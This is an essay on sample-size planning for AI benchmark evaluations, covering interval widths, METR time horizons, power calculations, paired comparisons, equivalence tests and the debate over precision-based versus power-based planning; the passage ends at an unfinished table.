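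Another answer uses the distance between decision levels. Suppose a developer would add some safeguards at a 50% solve rate and stronger ones at 70%. An interval less than 20 points wide cannot contain both levels, so a half-width just under 10 points rules out the worst confusion, and 97 tasks will do. It can still contain one of them. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% will leave the decision open however many tasks the evaluator adds. (Critics of precision planning say that a width chosen in this way is really a hidden test.)

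Or evaluators could agree on a norm, much as national opinion polls often interview about 1,000 people and report a margin of about 3 points. A norm would make results easier to compare and stop evaluators from deciding that whatever width they can afford is the width they need. But it could easily become as arbitrary as the 80% convention for power. Decision levels are the best basis where they exist, because they connect the width to what someone will do. Where they don't exist, evaluators can use the gap between models, which at least comes from data about the same test.

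### A capability that is not a percentage

Some capability estimates have no simple formula for the standard error. The best known is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates how well AI models work autonomously. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

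The make-up of that set shows why. Its 228 tasks, mostly in software, range from about a second to 30 hours of human time. To turn the results into a horizon, METR (2026) assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, according to 1/(1 + (t/H)^β), where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. It then finds the H and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. To get the interval, it randomly resamples the roughly 80 families of similar tasks, then the tasks in each family, then the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval.

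The total number of tasks is a poor guide to precision here. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows how the 95% intervals of four models changed. Because time horizons vary by multiples, the natural measure of an interval's width is its upper end divided by its lower end.

| Model | Horizon with 170 tasks (minutes) | Upper ÷ lower | Horizon with 228 tasks (minutes) | Upper ÷ lower |
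|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 4.1 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 3.4 | 60 (32 to 106) | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 4.1 | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170 to 729) | 4.3 |

With a third more tasks, the ratio barely changed for the first three models but fell by more than half for Opus 4.5, the strongest of the group. METR also revised or removed some of the old tasks, so the added tasks may not explain the whole change, but the pattern is what one would expect if tasks near a model's own horizon provide most of the information about that horizon.

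The fitted curve leads to the same conclusion, and to a rough planning rule. If the slope β is known and the tasks are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of H is about 1/(β√S), where S is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks and p is the model's chance of solving each one. A task at the horizon adds 0.25 to S. A task that the model almost always solves adds almost nothing. (Treating the slope as known is less of a stretch than it sounds. When METR predicted results on task families that it had left out of the fit, a single slope for all models did best.)

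An evaluator who wants to know H to within a factor of two either way needs a half-width of ln 2, or 0.69, on the logarithmic scale, which requires a standard error of 0.35. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a slope of about 0.6. S must therefore be about 22, which requires 89 tasks of about 12 hours each, with one attempt per task. Having a skilled person complete each task once to establish its length would take more than 1,000 hours. Repeated attempts by the model would reduce the number of tasks somewhat. Shorter and longer tasks also help, but less per task. The fourfold rule still applies, so narrowing the range to a factor of 1.4 would take 356 tasks of about 12 hours each.

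METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had measured human times for just five of them. As a result, its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had an extremely wide interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task in the set. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the estimate literally. A few tasks can change it a lot. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to just over 7 hours, almost entirely because of five tasks on AI research. Very easy tasks also affect it, because METR fits one smooth curve to all the tasks. Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success would have lowered the estimate to 9 hours, even though it would have raised the model's success rate.

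An evaluator can also get a narrower interval by assumption. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, looks at what this OpenAI model can do without first writing out its reasoning. The available tests had no long tasks, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. The post then adds ten hypothetical tests lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumes the model would fail them all. The horizon drops to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour, which excludes the first estimate. The assumption may well be reasonable, but the second interval depends on results that nobody observed.

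METR's intervals also leave out some uncertainty because they treat the human times as exact. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this kind of uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and it could not be detected by timing more tasks in the same way.

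Equal widths may not mean equal precision about capability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted more flexible curves to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. An interval from 3 to 30 minutes therefore covers a much smaller range of ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both span a factor of ten.

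Whether intervals this wide are good enough depends on what they are used for. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes them for failing to separate models that obviously differ, such as GPT-4 and the later Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose intervals overlap substantially. The overlap is weaker evidence of this than the post suggests, because both models attempted largely the same tasks. But the post has a point about successive models, and it grants that the trend over several years is visible. With the enlarged task set, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. The set's 228 tasks were enough to establish that growth was fast, but far too few to determine whether Opus 4.6 could handle six-hour or sixty-hour tasks.

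## Planning for power: comparing two models

The model that solved 62 of 100 tasks beat its predecessor by seven points. But with a separate set of 100 tasks for each model, the comparison had only a 17% chance of detecting a true gain of that size. The evaluator could have found this out beforehand with a power calculation. In a power calculation, the evaluator chooses the smallest difference the comparison should be able to detect and the desired probability of detecting it, then works out how many tasks are needed.

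### From a difference to a number of items

Suppose models A and B attempt the same n items, with K_A attempts per item for A and K_B for B. For each item, the evaluator subtracts B's average score from A's. The mean of the n differences is the estimated gap between the models, so the power calculation uses the variance of one such difference.

As before, x_A and x_B are the models' long-run average scores on an item, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances due to luck. Miller uses ω² for the variance of x_A − x_B across items:

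ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)

Luck adds σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B, since luck in one model's attempts is unrelated to luck in the other's. The standard error of the estimated gap is therefore:

SE = √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n)

The test calls the gap significant if the estimate is more than z_{α/2} standard errors from zero, where α is the false-positive rate the evaluator accepts. For α = 0.05 this multiplier is 1.96. If the true gap is δ, the estimates scatter around δ in a bell curve. For 80% of them to exceed the cut-off, the cut-off must lie 0.84 standard errors below δ. That second multiplier is z_β, where β is the accepted chance of missing the gap, here 20%. So δ has to equal (z_{α/2} + z_β) × SE, and solving for n gives Miller's formula:

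n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)²(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that n items detect with the stated power.

Miller's first example scores each model on the probability it gives to the right answer, which removes luck. With ω² equal to 1/9, an evaluator who wants to detect a gap of 3 points with 80% power needs n = 2.80² × (1/9)/0.03² questions, where 2.80 is the sum of the two multipliers. This gives 969 with unrounded multipliers, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. That is optimistic for most tests, because their scores include luck. If each model gets one pass-or-fail attempt per question and difficulty is spread evenly, luck adds 1/6 to the variance for each model, and the requirement rises to 3,876 questions.

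The example also contains an error. Miller gets an ω² of 1/9 from two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, but those values give an ω² of 1/12, for which 727 items are enough. An ω² of 1/9 fits a correlation of 1/3.

The second example keeps ω² at 1/9, includes luck, and fixes the test at 198 items. Raising the number of attempts per item from 1 to 10 for both models lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Those figures match 200 items, while the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6 for 198.) Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.6 points, because more attempts don't reduce ω².

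### Why both models should attempt the same items

The covariance in ω² is positive when the same items tend to be hard for both models, so part of the variation between items cancels. This happens only when both models are given the same items.

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) reports simulations based on the scores of 58 models on 80 shared items. Using the same items for both models reduced the minimum detectable effect by 41%, as much as nearly tripling the number of items would have. The reduction was large because differences between items, which cancel when both models answer the same ones, accounted for about three quarters of the variance in those scores.

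Using the same items for both models adds no cost when the evaluator runs both. Comparing the models item by item is harder when one score comes from another developer's report, because developers often publish only the total score and not the result on each item.

### Counting disagreements

With one right-or-wrong attempt per item, the calculation becomes much simpler. The difference on an item is 1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds, and 0 if they agree, so its square is 1 exactly when the models disagree. If d is the share of items on which they disagree, the variance of the difference is d − δ², which is close to d when the gap is small. All the variance terms in Miller's formula reduce to one number that the evaluator can count:

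Minimum detectable effect = (z_{α/2} + z_β)√(d/n)

This is the planning formula for McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test compares the number of items that only A got right with the number that only B got right, and does not use the other items.

Suppose the new model and its predecessor had attempted the same 100 tasks and disagreed on 20 of them. The minimum detectable effect would be 12.5 points, compared with 19.5 for separate sets of 100. Detecting a seven-point gain with 80% power would take 321 shared tasks, or 774 separate tasks for each model. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 49% of tasks, and shared tasks would give no more power than separate ones.

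Disagreement is lowest between close relatives. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, study models that developers have altered to run more cheaply, for example by storing their numbers less precisely. Such a model typically disagrees with the original on about 10% of items. If both solve about half of the items, an evaluator who treats the two scores as independent overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2. Kübler and colleagues could detect losses as small as 0.3 points by pooling several benchmarks. Since items on which the models agree provide no evidence about which is better, they recommend dropping items that are unlikely to produce a disagreement. They cut MMLU-Pro, a large benchmark of exam questions, by almost half and kept most of the disagreements. (The shortened test is no longer a fair measure of how capable either model is.)

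In *PolyRoute*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) apply the formula to a benchmark of 322 customer-support messages, which a model must send to the right department. They use a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, so the multipliers add to 3.42. The five best systems they trained for the task disagreed on 3.6% of messages on average, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 3.42 × √(0.036/322), or 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five was 2.8 points, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank them.

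The evaluation may be even less able to detect a gap than the formula suggests. Khan and Kumar K S list a minimum detectable effect of 3.3 points for systems that disagree on 3% of the messages, but the gap between two systems cannot exceed the share of items on which they disagree. Three percent is about ten messages, and an exact version of the test would be significant at the 1% level only if one system won all ten. At that level, the formula gives attainable effects only when the systems disagree on at least 12 messages.

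Published comparisons often use too few questions to reliably detect gains of the size they report. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) examines methods for choosing which frames of a long video to show a model when it answers questions. Papers on such methods typically report gains of 1 to 5 points, often from a few hundred questions. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect in Lin's comparisons was 8.3 to 10.4 points. On the full set of 900 questions, Lin's own method beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. When Lin drew random subsets of 200 questions from the 900, the sign of the difference flipped in 36% of them.

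Lin's study had three questions about each video, so the results were clustered, but accounting for this raised the standard errors by at most 2%. Clustering matters in a paired comparison only to the extent that the differences between the two models' scores are similar within a cluster. Those differences were similar within clusters in Lamberti's code-editing study, but hardly at all in Lin's.

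### Which difference to plan for

The formula needs a value for δ, and halving δ quadruples the number of items. Evaluators can set δ to the smallest effect of interest, the effect they expect, or an effect already reported.

Lakens prefers to plan for the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change a decision or conclusion. A company might decide that moving to a new model is worth the trouble only for a gain of at least 5 points. If it plans for 5 points with 90% power, it will miss a true gain of 5 points or more at most 10% of the time. Lakens accepts that the choice of value is partly subjective. But the company can defend its choice by explaining why it would switch models for a gain of 5 points but not 4, without having to guess how good the new model is.

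Planning for the expected effect requires that guess. An evaluator who plans for an expected difference of 10 points will have little power to detect a 5-point difference, even if 5 points would be enough to justify switching models. Evaluators also have an incentive to guess high, because a larger expected effect means fewer items to pay for.

Copying an effect from earlier work can be worse, even though it looks more objective. Suppose the true gain is 7 points, and several teams each test it with 100 separate tasks per model. Only estimates above about 13.6 points are significant. If only significant results get published, every published estimate will be at least about twice the true gain. A later evaluator who plans for a 14-point gain will use about 195 tasks per model and have 29% power to detect the true 7-point gain.

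A pilot avoids this filter if the evaluator uses its result regardless of the outcome, but pilots are usually too small to give a useful estimate. The pilot in Lamberti's study, with 42 pairs of runs, found a difference in partial-credit scores of 0.119 (standard deviation 0.309), with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.21. Planning for a difference at the upper end would require about 17 pairs, and planning for one at the lower end would require more than 1,100. One cautious option Lakens describes is to plan for the lower end of a 60% interval, which here gives about 120 pairs instead of the 55 based on the pilot's estimate. Lakens also warns that researchers tend to follow up only on pilots whose effects look large enough to study within budget, which reintroduces the filter.

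By 2020, language researchers had evidence that their tests were too small to reliably detect the gains they were claiming. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tests. They used earlier results to predict how often a new model would disagree with the best existing one, then calculated the minimum detectable effect at 80% power. The table compares that effect with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

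| GLUE test | Items | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of past claims of improvement came from comparisons with adequate power. The true share may be lower, because they predicted the size of each gain from other reported gains, which the same selection effect had probably inflated.

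After seeing the results, some researchers calculate power again, using the observed difference as δ. This "post-hoc power" adds no information because, as Lakens explains, it only restates the P value, and for a test like the one above, a P value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to a power of 50%.

### Why 80%?

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed 80% power as a default for researchers who had no better basis for choosing a value. He judged a false positive to be about four times as serious as a false negative. Since researchers already accepted a 5% risk of a false positive, they could accept a 20% risk of a false negative. Cohen called the default arbitrary but reasonable, and hoped that researchers would ignore it whenever they had grounds for another value.

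Evaluators of AI models often have grounds for choosing power above 80%. If the question is whether an update has made a model better at something dangerous, missing a real increase may be much worse than a false alarm. In Miller's first example, 80% power requires 969 items, 90% requires 1,298 and 95% requires 1,605. Moving from 80% to 90% halves the risk of a miss and requires only about a third more items.

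An evaluator who can't add items can raise the false-positive rate instead. With 100 shared items and 20% disagreement, a test at the 0.05 level misses a true seven-point gain 65% of the time. If someone has to choose a model anyway and both errors are equally harmful, the evaluator can raise the false-positive rate to about 30%, which lowers the miss rate to about 30%. That is still a poor test, but it is better for this decision than one that rarely gives a false positive and misses most real gains. An evaluator interested only in a change in one direction, as Kübler and colleagues are when they check for losses, can use a one-sided test, which needs about 21% fewer items at 80% power.

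### Showing that two models are equally good

A non-significant difference does not show that two models perform equally well: the interval for the seven-point gain reached as far as +21 points.

To support a claim of equality, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter. One test then tries to reject the hypothesis that A is worse than B by m or more, and another tries to reject the hypothesis that A is better by m or more. If both succeed at the 0.05 level, the evaluator can conclude that the difference is smaller than m. Equivalently, the evaluator can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test has its full 5% error rate on one side. Lin's 90% interval for the frame-selection method, on all 900 questions, ran from −1.2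 to +3.7 points. This establishes equivalence within 5 points but not within 3, so a small real gain remains possible.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many items it takes to show that a compressed model is within 2 points of the original. Developers regularly claim that compression barely reduces quality, but none of the 16 such claims Singh examined stated a margin in advance. Singh assumes a true difference of zero and uses n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × d/m², where m is the margin and d is the disagreement rate between the two models, taken from the public results of compressed models. At typical disagreement rates, this gives 2,164 items for MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 749 for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

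Those counts are too low for the 80% power Singh intends. If the models are truly equal, each of the two tests fails 20% of the time. The tests cannot both fail at once, so the failures add up to 40% and the power is 60%. To reach 80%, each test may fail only 10% of the time. This changes 0.84 to 1.28 and raises every count by 39%. The table gives Singh's counts, the corrected ones, and the number needed to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power.

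| Benchmark | Typical disagreement | Equivalence within ±2 points, Singh | Equivalence, true 80% power | Detecting a 2-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 | about 2,750 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 | about 1,500 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 | about 950 |
| All benchmarks together | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 | about 2,350 |

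The corrected counts show that ruling out a difference takes more items than detecting one, contrary to what Singh says. Likewise, in an example from Lakens, an experiment needs 136 participants per group to reject an effect and 133 to detect it, both with 90% power.

MMLU needs almost three times as many items as GPQA because compression changes whether the model gets an item right nearly three times as often on MMLU. GPQA is the harder test, but difficulty doesn't appear in the formula. An evaluator can't see how often these changes occur from the scores alone, because gains and losses on individual items cancel. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 compressed models had exactly the same score as the original, and 128 of those still differed in which items they got right. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often the two models being compared disagree. Singh's counts apply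 to a model and its compressed copy. For two models that disagree on 20% of items, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 4,300 items.

The counts also depend on the assumption that the true difference is zero. If compression actually lowers the score by 1 point, the true difference is only 1 point from the margin, and the MMLU requirement rises to about 8,700 items. Most public evaluations are too small to settle the question. About 70% of the comparisons in the older part of Singh's collection, and 78% in the newer part, showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

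### Ranking many models

A leaderboard of 13 models has 78 pairwise comparisons. If all 13 models were equally good, about four of those comparisons would still be significant at the 0.05 level, on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it applies the full correction only to the smallest P value and relaxes it step by step for the others.

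Lakens advises researchers to plan with the corrected α, since a stricter test needs more items. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares 37 models, the minimum detectable effect with 100 paired observations was 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison. Correcting for all 666 pairs raised it to 0.48, and returning it to 0.28 would take almost three times as many observations. The required sample size grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons because z_{α/2} grows slowly as α shrinks. In PolyRoute, the benchmark could separate 55 of 78 pairs before correction and 48 after it.

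*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, reanalyses nine models' MMLU scores from a 2024 Meta paper. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even though the test has 14,042 questions. One of them was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o.

That count of non-significant gaps is probably too high. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas treated the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. He notes that a paired test could only have lowered the count. All three gaps were close to significance, with a corrected P value of 0.065. If one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, a paired test of their 0.8-point gap would give a P value of about 0.003 before correction.

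How much to correct depends on which comparisons the conclusion uses. Someone who publishes a full ranking relies on every pair. A company that decided beforehand to compare one new model with its current one makes only one comparison and needs no correction, however many other models are on the leaderboard. If it instead picks the top model after seeing the scores, it has in effect compared them all. A developer testing 12 candidates against one existing model can plan for 12 comparisons instead of all 78 pairs, which at 80% power reduces the number of items needed by about a quarter.

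## How the two calculations convert, and the dispute over which to use

Miller's plan for a new evaluation uses 969 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. That sample size also determines how wide the confidence interval for the gap will be, because power and precision calculations use the same standard error (SE) and differ only in what they multiply it by.

The half-width of a 95% interval for the gap is h = 1.96 × SE. The smallest true gap that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level detects with the chosen power is δ = (1.96 + z_β) × SE, where z_β is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Dividing h by δ removes the standard error, and with it the sample size and the variance:

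h/δ = 1.96/(1.96 + z_β)

| Power against δ | Expected half-width | Sample size, relative to 50% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00δ | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.70δ | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.60δ | 2.7 |
| 95% | 0.54δ | 3.4 |
| 97.5% | 0.50δ | 4.0 |

The 969-question plan therefore has an expected half-width of 0.70 × 3, or about 2.1 points.

A half-width equal to δ gives only 50% power. An observed gap is significant when its interval excludes zero, so the gap must be larger than the half-width. If the true gap is one half-width, the estimates fall above and below that cut-off equally often. If the true gap is two half-widths, the test misses it only when the estimate is too low by at least a half-width, or 1.96 standard errors, which happens 2.5% of the time.

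Metcalfe (2011), in *Holding onto power*, used this relationship to argue against Bland's proposal to plan medical studies by interval width. Metcalfe objected that Bland's formula is much the same as the power formula, but without the multiplier that raises power above 50%. The objection is fair if a planner sets the half-width equal to the effect that matters. But a planner who sets it to half that effect has more power than most power calculations aim for.

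Precision planning has a reputation for needing larger samples, partly because people compare plans that aren't equivalent. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Precision-Based Sample Size Calculations* gives an example in which two people ask shoppers to take a survey, with success rates of 30% and 40%. Detecting the difference with 90% power takes 477 shoppers per group, while estimating it to within 5 points takes 692. The tutorial attributes the larger sample to the aim of estimating the difference precisely rather than just rejecting the hypothesis of no difference. A simpler explanation is that the precision plan has more power. Its half-width of 5 points is half of the 10-point difference, which converts to 97.5% power. A plan with 80% power needs about 350 per group and gives a half-width of 7 points. With 477 per group the half-width is 6 points, and planning for 6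 points from the start would give about 480.

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* similarly says that estimating a difference to within 0.2 standard deviations takes 193 participants per group, appreciably more than the 63 needed to detect a difference of 0.5. But a study with 63 per group would estimate the difference only to within 0.35, and a study with 193 would have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.29.

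The conversion applies to the interval for the gap between two models' scores, not to the interval around each model's own score. If an evaluator tests two models on separate sets of 385 items and each model solves about half, each score is measured to within 5 points, but the power to detect a 5-point gap between the models is only 28%.

### What the planner still has to decide

Because either calculation can be converted into the other, the choice between them mainly affects what the evaluator has to think about. Planning for power requires the evaluator to specify an effect and an acceptable risk of missing it, while planning for precision requires only an interval width, with no need to say which mistakes that width would prevent.

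Even people who favour power disagree about which effect to plan for. Lakens prefers the smallest effect of interest. Deborah Mayo (2026), in *How not to turn power on its head*, follows the medical statistician Stephen Senn in planning for the effect "we would really hate to miss", which is larger. Suppose a company would switch models for a 3-point gain but would seriously regret missing a gain only if it were at least 6 points. Planning for 6 points takes a quarter as many items as planning for 3. But a comparison with 80% power to detect a 6-point gain has 29% power to detect a 3-point gain, so the company will usually miss a 3-point gain it would have acted on.

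The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* points out that a test has as many levels of power as there are effects that could be of interest. A single power figure can hide this. The half-width can be stated without specifying an effect, which is one reason to include it even in a plan based on power.

The choice of calculation also tends to affect what evaluators report. Those who plan for a significant result will probably report whether they got one, while those who plan for a width will have an interval to report. An evaluator can plan for power and still report the interval, but people who want to replace power with precision are largely objecting to what happens when researchers leave the interval out.

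### The case for planning by width

In *The use of predicted confidence intervals when planning experiments* (1994), Steven Goodman and Jesse Berlin argued that researchers were confusing the roles of the two tools: confidence intervals should play an important part in choosing a sample size, and power should play none once the data are in. A planner can calculate in advance the intervals that various results would give. Under the 969-question plan, an observed gap of 3 points would give an interval from 0.9 to 5.1, and a gap of zero would give one from −2.1 to 2.1. An evaluator who finds that neither interval would be useful can change the plan before paying for it.

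Rothman and Greenland object that the philosophy of hypothesis testing has heavily influenced how researchers choose the size of a study. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, argues in *Yes on design analysis, No on “power,” No on sample size calculations* that nobody should care about the probability of getting a P value below 0.05, because a low P value should not count as success. He also prefers better measurements to larger samples, since a larger sample is a crude way to reduce variance and does not reduce bias. Giving both models the same items is one way to improve measurement. It reduces the standard error, so it helps equally whether researchers choose the sample size by interval width or by power.

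In a 2026 post, *Giving less power to statistical power*, Gelman recommends simulating a study with a sample of 100 and then adjusting the design until the estimates are accurate enough. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objected in the comments that it is inconsistent to oppose power calculations while criticizing psychologists for small samples. Gelman replied that he does power calculations "all the time", because people so often describe results by their significance, but that he is more interested in the size of effects and how uncertain the estimates are.

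*Giving less power to statistical power* (2025), by the statistician Megan Higgs and the biologist Valentin Amrhein, has the most practical proposal. Higgs and Amrhein ask researchers to draw a "quantitative backdrop" before they collect data, which is a number line of possible effects divided by what each would mean in practice. In their example, a drug has to lower blood pressure by at least 10 units to be clinically relevant, a reduction of less than 6 is clearly too small, and anything in between is a grey area. An interval narrower than 4 units can't include both a clearly relevant effect and a clearly irrelevant one, so the researchers plan for an interval that narrow. The interval may still fall in the grey area, which Higgs and Amrhein accept as a normal result of research.

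The divisions have to come from knowledge of the subject rather than from earlier estimates. A pilot that finds a reduction of 3 units doesn't justify enlarging the study until it can measure 3 units precisely, because a reduction that small would not matter to a patient. If researchers can't say which effects would matter, Higgs and Amrhein want them to admit that they can't justify any sample size. This rule is hard to follow in AI evaluation, where few people could say how much a 2-point gain on a benchmark matters. But researchers who use a default power calculation instead will still face the problem when the results arrive.

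### Is a width a hidden test?

Lakens reports a counter-argument by the psychologist Richard Morey, that most people who plan for a width want to distinguish the effect they observe from some other effect. If so, Morey argues, they are planning a hypothesis test and should design the study with enough power to reject the values they want to exclude.

Lakens gives the example of a researcher who expects a correlation of 0.4. A correlation below 0.2 would be too weak to support the theory, and one of 0.6 or more would be too strong for the proposed mechanism to explain. Planning for a half-width of 0.2, which seems natural, would make the study too small. The interval would be 0.4 wide, exactly the distance from 0.2 to 0.6, so it could exclude both values only if the observed correlation were almost exactly 0.4. Even if the theory is right, nearly every study of this size would fail to confirm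 it. A power calculation would show that the researcher needs a half-width of about 0.12, and nearly three times as many participants, to have an 80% chance of excluding both values.

The interval in the blood-pressure example also works as a test against an effect of 6 units. An interval 4 units wide has a half-width of 2, which is half the distance between 6 and 10. If the drug really lowers blood pressure by 10 units, the interval has a 97.5% chance of excluding 6. An 80% chance would require only about half as many patients, which might matter to an ethics committee. Higgs and Amrhein never mention the 97.5% figure, but they concede that a precision calculation can easily become a power calculation "in disguise". To avoid this, they advise working out the practical regions first rather than merely checking whether an interval contains some hypothesized value. This is good advice about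 interpretation, but the study still has error rates even if nobody calculates them.

Morey's argument is weaker when no decision depends on the result. An evaluator who publishes a model's solve rate for many readers can't know which values each of them will want to exclude, but they can all use the half-width to judge how precise the score is. When someone is comparing two models to choose between them, however, there is nearly always an effect that would change the choice, and a planner who specifies only a width hasn't accounted for it.

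### Power after the data are in

Researchers who get a non-significant result often want to know whether there was no effect or their study was too small to detect one. Some try to settle this by calculating post-hoc power, but because they use the observed effect, the calculation only restates the P value.

Post-hoc power is always below about 50% when a result is not significant, so it makes every study with such a result look too small. The University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* shows this with 2,000 simulated studies. In 2001 John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey pointed out that post-hoc power also rises as the result gets closer to significance. Anyone who treats high power as support for "no effect" would therefore find the most support in the results that come closest to showing an effect.

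Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, agrees about this calculation, which she calls "shpower", but thinks critics have wrongly extended the objection to all uses of power after the data are collected. In *Leisurely Cruise February 2026*, she distinguishes shpower from ordinary power, which researchers calculate for an effect chosen independently of the result. If a test had a high chance of detecting a 5-point gain and found nothing significant, this is evidence that the gain is less than 5 points, though not that it is zero. *Power and Severity with nonsignificant results* (Mayo, 2026) traces this reasoning to Jerzy Neyman, one of the inventors of power. In 1955 Neyman warned the philosopher Rudolf Carnap against treating a failure to reject a hypothesis as confirmation of it when the test had little chance of detecting that it was false.

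Ordinary power still ignores how close the result came to significance, so Mayo prefers a measure called severity. For the claim that the true gain is less than δ, severity is the probability that the test would have produced a larger gain than the observed one if the true gain were δ. If this probability is high, the data are good evidence for the claim. An evaluator can calculate severity from the same estimate and standard error used for a confidence interval. When δ is the upper end of the 95% interval, the claim's severity is 97.5%. Mayo and the advocates of intervals therefore differ less in practice than the tone of their dispute suggests.

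Schimmack (2026), in *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations*, defends even calculating power at the observed effect, within limits. He accepts that it can't explain a single non-significant result, but argues that critics apply a double standard when they dismiss such calculations as too uncertain. In one of his examples, a study with groups of 52 and 74 participants found an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.80, so its power could have been anywhere from 6% to 99%. He notes that a researcher who uses the same estimate to plan the next study faces the same uncertainty.

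Schimmack is right about plans based on an estimated effect, but an evaluator who chooses δ for what it would mean for a decision avoids this uncertainty, because δ is then not an estimate. Schimmack also identifies cases where calculating power from an estimated effect is informative. If a result is six standard errors from zero, even the lower end of its interval implies about 98% power. And if a long series of small studies all report significant results, their combined power may be too low for that record to be believable, which suggests that someone left out nonsignificant results.

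Evaluators can make a different mistake with significant results. Suppose the 969-question comparison, which had 80% power against a 3-point gap, finds a gap of 2.1 points, just enough for significance. *How not to turn power on its head* explains that this result is, if anything, a sign that the true gap is smaller than 3 points, because if the true gap were 3 points, 80% of such comparisons would find more than 2.1. An evaluator might mistakenly conclude from the test's power that the gain is at least 3 points. Reporting the interval, from about 0 to 4.2 points, makes this mistake less likely.

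However, reporting intervals does not protect against selective publication. Mayo (2026) notes in *'Low power' and an all too standard error* that if researchers report only significant results, the stated error rates no longer hold for the test or for the equivalent interval. With 100 separate tasks per model and a true gain of 7 points, about 85% of the intervals around significant results would contain the true gain, instead of 95%.

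### One comparison, planned four ways

Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace its current model. A gain of 5 points or more would clearly justify the cost of switching, a gain of less than 2 points clearly would not, and a gain in between might or might not. Both models attempt the same tasks, and their results differ on 20% of them. The table gives four possible plans and the interval the company would get under each if the new model scored 0.5 points higher than the old one.

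| Plan | Tasks | Half-width | Power against 5 points | Interval after a 0.5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
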